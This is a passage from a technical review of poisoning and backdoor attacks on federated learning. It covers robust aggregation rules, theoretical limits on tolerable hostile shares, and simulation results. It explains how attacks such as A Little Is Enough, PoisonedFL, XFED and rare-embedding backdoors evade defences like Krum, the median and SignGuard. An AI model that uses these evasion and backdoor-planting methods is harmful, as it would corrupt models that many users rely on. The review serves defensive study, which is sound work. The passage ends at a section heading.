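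Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turned this into a rule for choosing n. Let β be the largest hostile share that the aggregation rule is set to tolerate in a round, with β greater than M and less than one half. The share stays within β in all T rounds, with probability at least p, if

n ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(β, M)

D(β, M) = β ln(β/M) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/(1 − M))

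D measures how far the hostile share of the population is from the share the server can tolerate. To have a 99% probability of staying within a 40% tolerance for 3,000 rounds, the server needs about 41 clients per round if 10% of the population is hostile, and about 560 if 30% is. These numbers don't depend on the size of the population, though a server that selects every client in every round meets the condition automatically.

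### Two calculations about realistic attackers

Chen and colleagues argue that research on poisoning exaggerates how often attackers take part, and support this with two calculations. Both concern a system with 100 clients in which the server selects 10 at random each round.

Many published attacks assume a fixed number of attackers in every round. Chen and colleagues calculate that when a server makes 10 selections from 100 clients each round, an attacker must control at least 71 clients to have a 99% chance of placing four or more in a round. This figure is correct if the server can select the same client twice. If it selects 10 different clients, as servers normally do, 69 are enough. Their point still holds, because an attacker who controls two thirds of the clients doesn't need a sophisticated attack. But model replacement needs only one attacker in one round, and with five hostile clients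 among the 100, about 42% of rounds include at least one.

In the second calculation, an attack has to last for five consecutive rounds. A client has a 10% chance of selection in each round, so Chen and colleagues put the probability at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and call the attack "almost impossible". But that is the probability that one particular client takes part in five particular rounds. An attacker with several clients can use whichever of them the server selects. With five hostile clients, the chance that each of five successive rounds contains at least one is 0.42⁵, or about 1.2%, more than a thousand times higher. The attacker can also wait, and the chance that such a run occurs somewhere in 100 rounds is about 52%.

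Five hostile clients in 100 is a much larger share than an attacker is likely to control among millions of phones. If 0.01% of clients are hostile and each round uses 1,000 clients, the chance that five given successive rounds all include a hostile client is about 0.0008%, and the chance of such a run occurring in 3,000 rounds is only about 2%. With these numbers, Chen and colleagues' conclusion holds even though their calculation covers only one client. It no longer holds if the operator increases each round to 5,000 clients, because the chance for five given rounds rises to about 0.9% and 3,000 rounds would contain about 17 such runs.

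## What theorems say about how many hostile clients can be tolerated

One hostile client can force a weighted average to any value, so changing the weights does not protect the server. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) therefore proposed one of the first robust aggregation rules in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Such rules replace the average with a result that a minority of clients cannot move very far. Theorems show that these rules can tolerate only a limited share of hostile clients, and that some error remains however many honest clients join.

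### Three rules applied to seven numbers

Suppose a model has one parameter and seven clients take part in a round. Five honest clients send 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16, which average 11. Two hostile clients send 90 and 100, which raises the average of all seven to 35.

The median is the middle value when the seven numbers are in order, here 12. If the model has many parameters, the server takes the median for each one separately.

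The trimmed mean discards a fraction β of the numbers at each end and averages the rest. If the server discards two at each end, 10, 12 and 16 remain and average 12.7. The server has to trim enough, because if it discards only one at each end, the 90 stays in and the average rises to 27.4.

Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, selects one client's entire update. If h of the n clients in the round are assumed to be hostile, the server scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − h − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. In the example, each number is compared with its three nearest neighbours. For 10, these are 9, 8 and 12, so its score is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. For 90, they are 100, 16 and 12, so its score is 11,660. Krum selects 10, which has the lowest score of all the numbers.

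Krum leaves out distant updates because two attackers could otherwise exploit them. Suppose the server instead selected the number with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, which is the one nearest the average. If the two hostile clients sent 545 and 100, the seven numbers would average 100, and the server would select the hostile 100.

A variant called MultiKrum averages several of the best-scoring updates. The table compares the rules when the two hostile clients send extreme values and when they both send 14, which is within the range of the honest clients' values.

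| Rule | Hostile clients send 90 and 100 | Both hostile clients send 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 35 | 11.9 |
| Median | 12 | 12 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 12.7 | 12 |
| Krum | 10 | 14 |
| MultiKrum, best five | 11 | 11.8 |

Krum does worse against the modest attack. The two hostile updates are identical, so each has a neighbour at distance zero, which gives each a score of 8.

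### Why half is the usual limit

As long as most clients are honest, the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values. Once half the clients are hostile, no rule that relies on the updates alone can give a useful guarantee. For example, if five clients send 10 and five send 100, the server cannot tell from those values which group is honest. The share of hostile clients at which a guarantee fails is called the breakdown point.

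Krum's guarantee requires n > 2h + 2, which allows up to 48 hostile clients in a round of 100. It also requires the honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution, with noise that is small compared with the length of the true gradient. Under these conditions, Blanchard and colleagues prove that the update Krum chooses points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient.

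The noise condition becomes stricter as the number of clients in a round grows. If a tenth of the clients are hostile, the formula requires the noise to be below about 4.8% of the gradient's length with 100 clients, and below about 0.64% with 1,000. To meet the stricter limit, each client would have to compute its gradient from about 57 times as many examples. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it does not prove that Krum gets worse in large rounds. But Krum uses only one client's update however many clients there are, so it lacks the noise reduction that averaging provides.

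### What additional clients contribute

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how accurate a model can be when the server uses the median or the trimmed mean. In their setting, all N clients take part in every round, each has s training examples, and all the examples come from the same distribution. A share M of the clients is hostile. These clients know everything about the system and can send anything.

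Their simplest result is for the trimmed mean and a strongly convex loss, meaning that the model's error as a function of its parameters is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. If the server trims a share proportional to M, and no smaller than M, the trained parameters end up within a distance of this order from the best ones:

M/√s + 1/√(sN)

The formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the total number of examples, sN, grows. The first term is the error attackers can add, and it does not depend on N. An honest client with s examples computes a gradient that is off by roughly 1/√s, and attackers who stay within that variation can shift the result by about M times that amount. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the formula's dependence on M, s and N.

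With M at 1%, s at 100 and every constant set to 1, the terms are as follows.

| Clients, N | Attackers' term | Sampling term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

The terms are equal at N = 1/M², which is 10,000 clients when M is 1%. Adding clients beyond that point improves the model very little. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest 0.01% as the practical limit for model poisoners, and at that share the terms are equal at 100 million clients. None of the keyboard populations that Xu and colleagues list is that large, so adding honest clients to them would still help.

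These crossing points are only illustrations, because the constants are unknown and the number of parameters, d, can change the results greatly. The upper bound for the trimmed mean has d in both terms, so it cancels out. The bound for the median and the lower bound for all algorithms have an extra factor of √d in the sampling term, which moves the crossing to roughly d/M². For a keyboard model with 2.4 million parameters and a 1% share, the crossing is at roughly 24 billion clients.

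The theorem for the median does not apply to such a model at realistic sizes, because one of its conditions would require well over ten million clients to take part in every round, and Google's rounds had about 6,500. For losses that are not bowl-shaped, as with neural networks, Yin and colleagues prove only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small.

The median has an additional error of order 1/s when honest gradients are skewed. With 100 examples per client, this error is 0.01, ten times the attackers' term in the table, and adding clients does not reduce it. The trimmed mean avoids this error, but it needs an upper limit on the hostile share and honest gradients that rarely take extreme values.

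### How attackers hide within honest variation

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits this leeway. The attacker computes honest updates on the clients it controls and uses them to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter across all clients. All its clients then send μ + zσ, with z small enough that some honest clients' values are even further from the mean. Together, the hostile clients and those honest clients form a majority at or beyond the attacker's value, which moves the median to that value.

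With 24 hostile clients among 50, the attacker needs two honest clients whose values are more extreme than its own to reach a majority of 26. Baruch and colleagues calculate that z can be 1.75. But their formula takes a fraction of all 50 clients, and only 26 are honest, so on average only one honest client would lie beyond that point. To expect two, the attacker has to lower z to about 1.43. By the same corrected calculation, attackers with 1% of a large population can move the median by only about 0.013σ, whether there are one million clients or ten million.

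Krum is vulnerable because it measures distance over all parameters together. If honest updates vary independently by σ in each of d parameters, a typical one lies about σ√d from the mean. The hostile update lies only zσ√d away, so when z is below 1 it is more central than most honest updates. Krum was designed to select central updates, and copies of the hostile update sent by other attackers also improve its score.

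A result within the honest range can still move the model the wrong way. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two hostile clients send −4 and −2, so the median of all five values is −0.1. The example shows how easily the median fails when the honest average is small compared with the differences between clients, as it often is late in training. Baruch and colleagues report that with 20% of clients hostile, small shifts in the values those clients sent reduced the accuracy of an image classifier by 50%.

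### The error that heterogeneity leaves

If all clients draw their data from the same distribution, giving each client more examples brings their gradients closer together and leaves attackers less room to deviate unnoticed. But clients with different data distributions have different gradients even with unlimited examples. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example with an odd number of clients, where about half hold +1 and the rest hold −1. The true average is close to 0, but the median and Krum both return +1 or −1, even without an attacker. Hostile clients can exploit these differences by copying one honest client exactly, which gives that client's data too much influence, and no filter can distinguish the copies from the original.

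A better rule cannot remove the problem entirely. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are hostile, and the server receives the value 10 from 10 clients, 0 from 80 and −10 from 10. If the clients that sent −10 are hostile, the honest average is about 1.1. If the clients that sent 10 are hostile, it is about −1.1. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives is wrong by at least 1.1 in one of them. With 1,000 clients in the same proportions, the unavoidable error is still 1.1.

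Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. For any training algorithm, the honest clients could hold datasets on which the remaining error is at least of order Mζ²/μ, where ζ² is the variance of the honest clients' gradients and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Training longer or adding more clients does not reduce this bound.

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule by the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates, in the worst case. If h of the n clients in a round are hostile, no rule can guarantee a value below h/(n − 2h). This equals M/(1 − 2M), where M = h/n is the hostile share, so the bound depends only on that share and not on the number of clients.

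With 10 hostile clients in 100, the limit is 0.125. The formulas of Bareilles and colleagues put Krum's worst-case value between about 1.2 and 6.6, and MultiKrum's between 0.5 and 2.6 when it averages the best 90 updates. All these values are almost the same as they would be with 100 hostile clients in 1,000. Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after Blanchard and colleagues introduced it.

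In the worst case, the unavoidable distance is larger than the formula of Yin and colleagues gives. With 1% of clients hostile, it is about a tenth of the honest clients' standard deviation, instead of about a hundredth. Yin and colleagues assume well-behaved data from a single distribution, whereas the worst case allows any arrangement of the honest updates.

Heterogeneity can also lower the breakdown point. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, assume that the variance of the honest gradients is at most G² + B²‖g‖², where g is their average. G measures the disagreement that remains when g is zero, and B measures how quickly disagreement grows with the length of g. A guarantee is then possible only if

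M < 1/(2 + B²)

With B = 0 the limit is one half, with B = 1 it is a third, and with B = 2 it is a sixth. Below the limit, the remaining error in the loss is at least

(G²/8μ) × M/(1 − (2 + B²)M)

This formula does not contain the number of clients either. If B = 1, increasing the hostile share from 10% to 30% makes the second factor 21 times larger.

Overestimating the number of attackers can also limit training. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) considers a server that designs its rule for ĥ hostile clients when the true number h is smaller. For some honest datasets, the squared gradient then stays at or above ĥG²/(n − h − ĥ). In a round of 100 clients with one attacker, this lower bound is about 0.01G² if the server assumes one attacker and 0.25G² if it assumes 20. Rules that don't need an estimate of the number of attackers may still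 depend on assumptions about the attack. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) points out that defences based on an update's length assume that attackers change that length.

Bucketing, a method from Karimireddy and colleagues, makes Krum and the median safer on heterogeneous data. The server puts updates into random groups and averages each group before it applies a robust rule. Groups of two halve the variance, but one hostile client corrupts its whole group, so the hostile share can double. Bucketing also does not remove the error that the lower bounds describe.

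That error does disappear if a single model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. All honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same point, so they differ less and less as training approaches it, and attackers have less variation to hide in. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for sufficiently small hostile shares and argue that modern neural networks are usually large enough to fit the data this well. That seems doubtful for a small keyboard model, because people continue the same phrase with different words and no single prediction fits them all.

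### Certified predictions from many models

The theorems above limit how far attackers can move the parameters, which does not determine whether a particular prediction changes. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, prove guarantees about individual predictions. In their method, the server draws many random groups of k clients, trains a separate model with each group, and classifies each input by a vote among the models. A hostile client can influence only the models whose groups include it.

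If m of the N clients are hostile, a random group contains none of them with probability

r = C(N − m, k)/C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. In the worst case, every affected model switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up. The leading label still wins if its original lead, as a fraction of all votes, is greater than 2(1 − r).

With 1,000 clients, 20 of them hostile, and groups of 10, about 82% of groups are free of attackers, so a lead of more than 37 percentage points is safe. Cao and colleagues tested this case on images of handwritten digits and could certify, for 88% of the test images, that the vote would be correct whatever the hostile clients did. With a million clients and 20,000 attackers, the required lead would be almost exactly the same. With only 20 attackers among the million, the required lead would fall to 0.04 points.

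The server in that test trained 500 models instead of one, each on data from only ten clients, and all 500 must vote on every prediction. Smaller groups tolerate more attackers but learn from less data. With groups of ten, the method cannot certify any prediction once the hostile share exceeds about 6.7%, because the required lead is then more than 100 percentage points. Cao and colleagues prove that no stronger certificate is possible without further assumptions about how the individual models learn.

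### Training under a hostile majority

Defences can work against a hostile majority if the server has reliable data of its own to check updates against. List-decodable learning needs no such data, but it does not produce a single trustworthy model. In *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2025), the server keeps a list of models, at least one of which should be good.

In each round, the server picks a model from the list at random and sends it to one random client for training. It adds the result to the list and sends the whole list to all clients. Every client votes for the model that performs best on its own data, and the server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

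If a share γ of the clients is honest, the list needs at least 1/γ models, rounded down. With 30% honest clients, for example, the server keeps three models and holds four during the vote. If the honest clients agree on the best model, it gets at least 30% of the votes. Even if the hostile clients divide their 70% among the other three, at least one of those gets less than 30%. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes, so the honest clients' choice stays on the list.

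The theorem assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution, that the loss is strongly convex, and that honest clients can estimate each model's error accurately. Having more clients does help here, because honest clients' estimation errors are then less likely to make a vote come out wrong. But only one client trains in each round, while every client must download the whole list. If an attacker created fake clients until only 1% were honest, the list would need 100 models. Even then, the server would not know which model was good, and each client would have to choose one using its own data.

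### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy, which Google used for its keyboard models, also limits poisoning. The server bounds the length of each update and adds random noise to the total, so no single client can change the probability of any training outcome by more than a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. Differential privacy was designed to prevent the model from revealing a client's data, but the same limit applies to a client that tries to plant a backdoor.

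The guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of cooperating attackers, because k clients together can change a probability by a factor of up to e^(kε). Suppose ε is 0.5 and honest training would produce a certain harmful model with a probability of 0.1%. One hostile client can raise this to at most 0.16%, and ten can raise it to at most 15%. With fourteen, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts the probability.

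Here the guarantee depends on the number of attackers rather than their share, since adding honest clients does not change kε if the noise stays the same. But a larger system can tolerate more noise, because the server divides the noise by the number of clients when it averages their updates. If the operator increases the noise in proportion to the number of clients, ε falls by roughly the same factor, and the guarantee again depends on the attackers' share.

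The guarantee also depends on the limit on length, which a model poisoner can skip if the phones apply it themselves.

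## What simulations show about lowering a model's accuracy

Simulations measure what known attacks do, while theorems cover the worst possible attack, which may be one that nobody has found. In a simulation, a researcher divides a public dataset among many simulated clients, makes some of them hostile, and compares the trained model with one trained without attackers. Published drops in accuracy range from almost nothing to enough to leave the model little better than guessing. Much of the difference comes from the share of clients that each researcher makes hostile.

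### Attacks at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues make the main experimental case that large federated systems resist untargeted poisoning. Earlier studies typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, used all of them in every round and made 20% to 50% of them hostile. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead limited data poisoners to 0.1% of clients and model poisoners to 0.01%. They based these limits on surveys and discussions among specialists, not on a count of hostile devices, so the figures are expert judgement.

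The simulations covered three tasks. In FEMNIST, the model reads handwritten letters and digits from 3,400 writers. Each writer's images were split among ten clients, making 34,000 clients in total. In CIFAR-10, the model recognises objects in small photographs. In Purchase, it sorts shoppers into 100 groups by what they bought.

The data poisoners mislabeled their examples and trained on far more of them than an honest client would. A hostile FEMNIST client had 20,000 images, most of them noisy copies, compared with about 20 for an honest client. Larger poisoned datasets produce longer updates, which do more damage. The model poisoners took an update that pointed the wrong way and multiplied it by a huge number, such as 10²⁰.

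The table gives the results for plain averaging from the introduction to the paper.

| Task | Clients, N | Selected per round, n | Rounds | Accuracy without attack | With 0.1% data poisoners | With 0.01% model poisoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

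Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in realistic cross-device systems. They attribute this to the server selecting so few clients that many rounds contain no attacker.

For data poisoning, the conclusion seems sound. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a hostile phone could process at most 100 times as many examples as an average honest client, but their FEMNIST attackers used 1,000 times as many. The researchers recommend that operators cap the number of examples per client. The app can enforce this cap because a data poisoner does not alter the app's software.

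### The best round and the last round

The conclusion about model poisoning is weaker, because the accuracies in the table are the highest that each model reached in any round. Under plain averaging, the final model can be far less accurate than that. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that once the server selects a single model poisoner, the model stops learning.

An attack that barely lowers a model's best accuracy can still leave the final model useless. With 0.01% of clients hostile and 50 selected per round, the server takes about 200 rounds on average to select its first attacker. By then the FEMNIST model may already have learned most of what it can, so its best accuracy is close to normal. But the server has about a 92% chance of selecting at least one attacker during the 500 rounds, and an update multiplied by 10²⁰ destroys the model.

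Accuracy in the best round is a reasonable measure if the operator tests every version of the model and keeps the best. The operator could then release the version from just before the attack. But to train further, the operator would have to keep the attacker out, and secure aggregation hides which client sent the bad update.

The result also depends on small rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention production rounds of up to 5,000 clients. At that size, the server would select its first model poisoner after two or three rounds on average, when the model had barely begun to learn. In their own test of round size, with 1% of clients hostile, larger rounds did make model poisoning under plain averaging more damaging, but they had no noticeable effect on the other attacks.

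The 2021 version of the paper also gives conflicting accuracy losses for FEMNIST. For model poisoning, the loss is 10 percentage points in the introduction, as in the table, but about 2 in the results section. For data poisoning, it is 2 points in the introduction and about 5 in the results section. Luck could explain some of the gap for model poisoning, because the outcome depends on when the server selects an attacker. In about 22% of runs, the server would select one within the first 50 rounds.

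The two smaller simulations also have too few clients to represent a share of 0.01% directly. That share is 3.4 clients out of 34,000, but only half a client out of 5,000 and a tenth of a client out of 1,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues do not explain how they simulated a fraction of a client. They may have given every selected client a 0.01% chance of being hostile, which would imitate a larger population. If they instead rounded up to one hostile client, the true share among CIFAR-10's 1,000 clients was 0.1%, and the table overstates the damage at 0.01%.

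### Results with norm bounding and robust rules

The evidence is more reliable for systems that limit each client's influence. No single update can destroy the model in these systems, so the accuracy from the best round is less misleading.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attacked these systems with their own method, projected gradient ascent. The hostile client changes its copy of the model to increase the error on its data, then adjusts the length of the update to suit the server's rule. Under norm bounding, they assume the attacker knows the limit τ and sends an update of exactly that length. Under the trimmed mean, the attacker tries a range of lengths and keeps the one that moves the result furthest. Under MultiKrum, it looks for the longest update that the rule will still select.

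At the shares of hostile clients considered practical, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point on any task, whether the server used norm bounding, the trimmed mean or MultiKrum. With 1% of clients hostile, most losses were still below one point. At 10%, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding on FEMNIST and about as much on CIFAR-10, although the trimmed mean has stronger theoretical guarantees.

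A slow attack might need more time, so Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran training for 5,000 rounds with model poisoners making up 0.1% of clients, ten times their practical limit. Accuracy was unaffected with MultiKrum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding. The result for norm bounding fits the earlier calculation, in which hostile updates at a 0.1% share can push the model by about 5τ in total over 5,000 rounds, compared with 0.5τ at 0.01%.

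A defence can itself lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with no attackers, norm bounding and the trimmed mean matched plain averaging at 86.6%, MultiKrum reached 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, so using it lowered accuracy far more than any of the attacks did at realistic shares of attackers. Defences also differ in how much computation they need. MultiKrum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons in a round of 5,000 clients, whereas norm bounding measures each update once.

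In cross-silo training, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning, because they consider model poisoning unlikely there. They simulated organisations that each collect data from many people, some of whom supply poisoned examples. The attack had a negligible effect even under plain averaging, whether the hostile people were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. This test does not cover an organisation that is itself dishonest.

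### Random selection and unequal clients

Chen and colleagues, who also think research exaggerates the danger of poisoning, built TFLlib, a test system that trains models on images, text and tables. It averages results over the last 10% of rounds, so an earlier peak does not raise the score of a model that collapses late in training.

The server selects 10 of 100 clients at random each round, as in the calculations. Between 1% and 10% of the clients are hostile, and the server uses plain averaging with no defence. In the "ideal" setting, clients have similar data and equally reliable devices. In the "practical" setting, their data differ, slower devices train less, and some updates fail to arrive.

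TFLlib includes about ten untargeted attacks, but the paper's March 2026 version leaves out their results as incomplete, so it gives no figures for how much an untargeted attacker can lower accuracy. It reports results only for backdoors, and shows them as graphs.

In the ideal setting, several backdoor attacks succeeded almost completely on many datasets. In the practical setting, success varied much more:

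- **Hospital records (Texas100).** Edge-case attacks, which use unusual inputs that honest clients rarely have, remained effective at every hostile share. Model replacement was much less successful, as were Neurotoxin, which targets parameters that honest training seldom changes, and the distributed backdoor attack, which divides a trigger among several clients.
- **Shopping records (Purchase100).** The distributed attack succeeded at one hostile share, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would notice. Model replacement mostly failed.
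- **Photographs and text (CIFAR-10, IMDB and AGNews).** Several attacks still had high success rates.

More attackers did not always produce a stronger backdoor, and the attack's success often varied from round to round. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to random selection, which prevents attackers from taking part whenever they like. Their comparison does not isolate this effect because, according to their appendix, the server selects attackers at random in both settings. The settings differ in the clients' data, devices and connections.

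The poor results for model replacement also need careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues exclude scaled-up updates from their threat model because these visibly harm ordinary accuracy, but the multiplier is what lets one client outweigh the rest in model replacement. An attacker who wants to keep a backdoor hidden may avoid scaling, but one who only wants to ruin the model has no such reason to avoid it.

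The shares of malicious clients that Chen and colleagues describe as realistic, 1% to 10%, are 100 to 1,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues give for model poisoners. A simulation with 100 clients cannot test an attack by less than 1% of them, because a single client is 1% of the population.

### Attacks that keep one direction

Some newer attacks do much more damage against robust rules. PoisonedFL, which Xie, Fang and Gong published in 2025, uses fake clients that push the model in the same direction throughout training. Earlier attacks often chose a new direction each round, so their effects partly cancelled out. A hundred pushes of equal length in the same direction move the model about 10 times as far as a hundred in unrelated directions.

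The attacker needs only the models that the server sends out, and no information about honest clients' data or updates. The calculation for norm bounding still holds when the attack direction is constant, because the total of Mτ per round already assumes that every hostile update points the same way.

### Attackers that do not communicate

Most attacks on robust rules need hostile clients to share their updates, and security software might detect that communication. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) presents an attack for clients that never contact one another. Its imagined scenario is malware that infects many phones and then works independently on each.

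In XFED, the hostile client first trains honestly. Write φ for the resulting model, treated as a list of parameters, and ‖φ‖ for the length of that list. The client sends

φ − μφ/‖φ‖

This shrinks every parameter towards zero by the same proportion. For example, a model with only two parameters, 3 and 4, has length 5. With μ = 2, the client would send 1.8 and 2.4. All clients start the round from the same model, so the hostile ones shrink nearly the same parameters and reinforce one another without communicating.

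μ is hard to choose. The attack has little effect if μ is too small, and the server's filter removes the update if it is too large. The client cannot see honest updates, so it estimates their normal variation from changes in the server's model. Suppose one parameter changed by 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 in the last five rounds. The median change is 0.3, and the median distance from it is 0.1. The client adds four times that distance to the median, which gives 0.7. It repeats this for every parameter and uses the length of the resulting vector as μ.

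The drop in accuracy depends on the multiplier. Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits against clipped clustering, a defence that limits the length of updates, sorts them into two groups and averages the larger group. Accuracy fell by 80 points with a multiplier of 4, but by only 2.5 points with a multiplier of 100.

The method suits cross-silo training, but it is less clear how it would work on phones. In one of the cross-device tests, the server selected 1% of clients per round for 500 rounds, so a client took part about five times on average. A phone that received the model only when selected could not measure changes from one round to the next. The attack, as Mouri and colleagues describe it, assumes that clients receive the model in every round.

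### The same share with a hundred times more clients

Mouri and colleagues ran XFED and PoisonedFL on the Purchase task with two population sizes. One test had 100 clients, all of which took part in every round. The other had 10,000, of which the server selected 100 per round. In both, 20% of the clients were hostile; for PoisonedFL, these were fake clients. Comparing the two is close to a direct test of whether a larger population protects the server when the attackers' share stays the same.

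The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost, averaged over the last 10% of rounds. Without an attack, accuracy was about 72% to 75%. SignGuard, one of the defences, groups updates by their proportions of positive and negative values and keeps the largest group. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own small, clean dataset.

| Server's rule | XFED, 100 clients | XFED, 10,000 clients | PoisonedFL, 100 clients | PoisonedFL, 10,000 clients |
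|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 67.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 72.1 |
| Median | 36.3 | 44.7 | 35.7 | 43.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 43.4 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 62.2 |
| MultiKrum | 17.5 | 40.2 | 4.7 | 41.4 |
| Clipped clustering | 68.9 | 70.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| SignGuard | 68.0 | 72.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| FLTrust | 8.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The larger population gave no general protection. Mouri and colleagues tested XFED against ten rules and defences, and it did more damage with 10,000 clients against eight of them. It did less damage against FLTrust and against FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another.

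One likely reason for the greater damage is that spreading the same dataset over 10,000 clients leaves each with about 16 examples, compared with about 1,570 when there are 100. Honest updates then vary more, which makes hostile updates harder to distinguish from them, as the formula of Yin and colleagues predicts. New clients in a real system would bring their own data, so this effect need not occur there. Random selection also makes the hostile share vary between rounds. When the server selects 100 clients from a population that is 20% hostile, more than a quarter of those selected are hostile in about 9% of rounds.

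A test on handwritten characters, with 50,000 clients and 500 taking part in each round, gave similar results. With 20% of clients hostile, XFED reduced accuracy by 61 points under plain averaging and PoisonedFL by 59. Under MultiKrum, XFED reduced it by 16 points and PoisonedFL by 20. Under SignGuard, XFED reduced it by 65 points and PoisonedFL by 8. XFED's main advantage is therefore against defences that look for unusual updates, while PoisonedFL does about as well or better against several simpler rules.

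Older attacks were also effective in some of these tests. MPAF, in which fake clients pull the model towards one with poor accuracy, lowered accuracy by 70 points, to about 1%, under plain averaging with 50,000 clients. Against SignGuard, it lowered accuracy by 9 points. Min-Max, in which attackers send updates no further from the honest ones than the honest ones are from each other, lowered accuracy by 50 points against SignGuard, but Mouri and colleagues gave the attacker access to the updates on all the clients it controlled.

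FLTrust was the most consistent defence, but it depends on the server having suitable data. In the Purchase test with 100 clients, XFED lowered accuracy by 8.8 percentage points when the server's dataset was fairly balanced and by 17.1 when 90% of it came from one category. Accuracy without any attack was also lower with the unbalanced dataset, at 60.2% compared with 73.9%. FLTrust also does not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

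### The disagreement about shares

Mouri and colleagues reject the view that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems, but their main tests make 20% of clients hostile, which is 2,000 times the practical limit of 0.01% for model poisoners. Even their lowest share, 1%, is 100 times that limit. In the test with 10,000 clients, XFED lowered accuracy against SignGuard by 22 points when 5% of clients were hostile and by 73 points at 20%. These results do not contradict the small losses that Shejwalkar and colleagues found under norm bounding at 0.01%.

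Mouri and colleagues also did not test norm bounding on its own, although it needs little computation and Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend it. Clipped clustering limits the length of updates but then discards the smaller group of them, so its failure does not show how norm bounding alone would perform.

The two groups mainly disagree about how many clients an attacker could control. Shejwalkar and colleagues think breaking into phones is too expensive for an attacker to control more than about 0.01% of clients. Mouri and colleagues think malware could reach a much larger share because the infected phones need no central control. Avoiding communication makes the attack easier to run but does not reduce the number of phones needed.

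## What simulations show about planting backdoors

To plant a backdoor, attackers mainly have to outweigh the honest clients whose data include the chosen input. If only a few clients have such data, few honest updates counteract the backdoor. Lowering a model's accuracy in general requires outweighing honest clients on inputs that nearly all of them have.

### Why a rare input needs less influence

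Suppose a keyboard has a million users, 100 of them hostile, and one user in 10,000 types the phrase that the attackers have chosen. Only about 100 of the 999,900 honest phones then hold examples of how the phrase really continues, so only those phones directly counter the 100 attackers. Doubling the number of honest users raises that count to about 200, which still dilutes the attack, but most of the added users don't directly counter it. If the attackers invent a trigger that nobody else types, none of the added users do.

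This picture is simplified, because honest training on other phrases also changes parameters that the backdoor relies on and can accidentally damage it. How often that happens depends on the model. In the word-prediction model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, 94% of the parameters were word embeddings. Each embedding belongs to one word and changes only when a client's data contain that word, so a rare word's embedding tends to keep the values the attacker gave it. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that exploits this by poisoning only the embeddings of rare trigger words.

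Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, proved a limit on how far a network's parameters have to move to hold a backdoor. Suppose that altering each of k chosen inputs by at most ε would already fool the network. Then there is a change to one layer, of size at most

ε√k/ρ

that makes the network give the attacker's answers to the unaltered inputs and leaves its answers to the training data as they were. The number ρ measures how distinctly the layer represents different inputs. A backdoor for fewer inputs therefore needs a smaller change, and the number of clients does not enter the formula. A second bound shows that the change has to be larger when the chosen inputs closely resemble ordinary ones. The proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are training examples, which large datasets rule out, so it explains why backdoors can be small but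 does not predict their size in practice.

### Eight attackers among 83,293 participants

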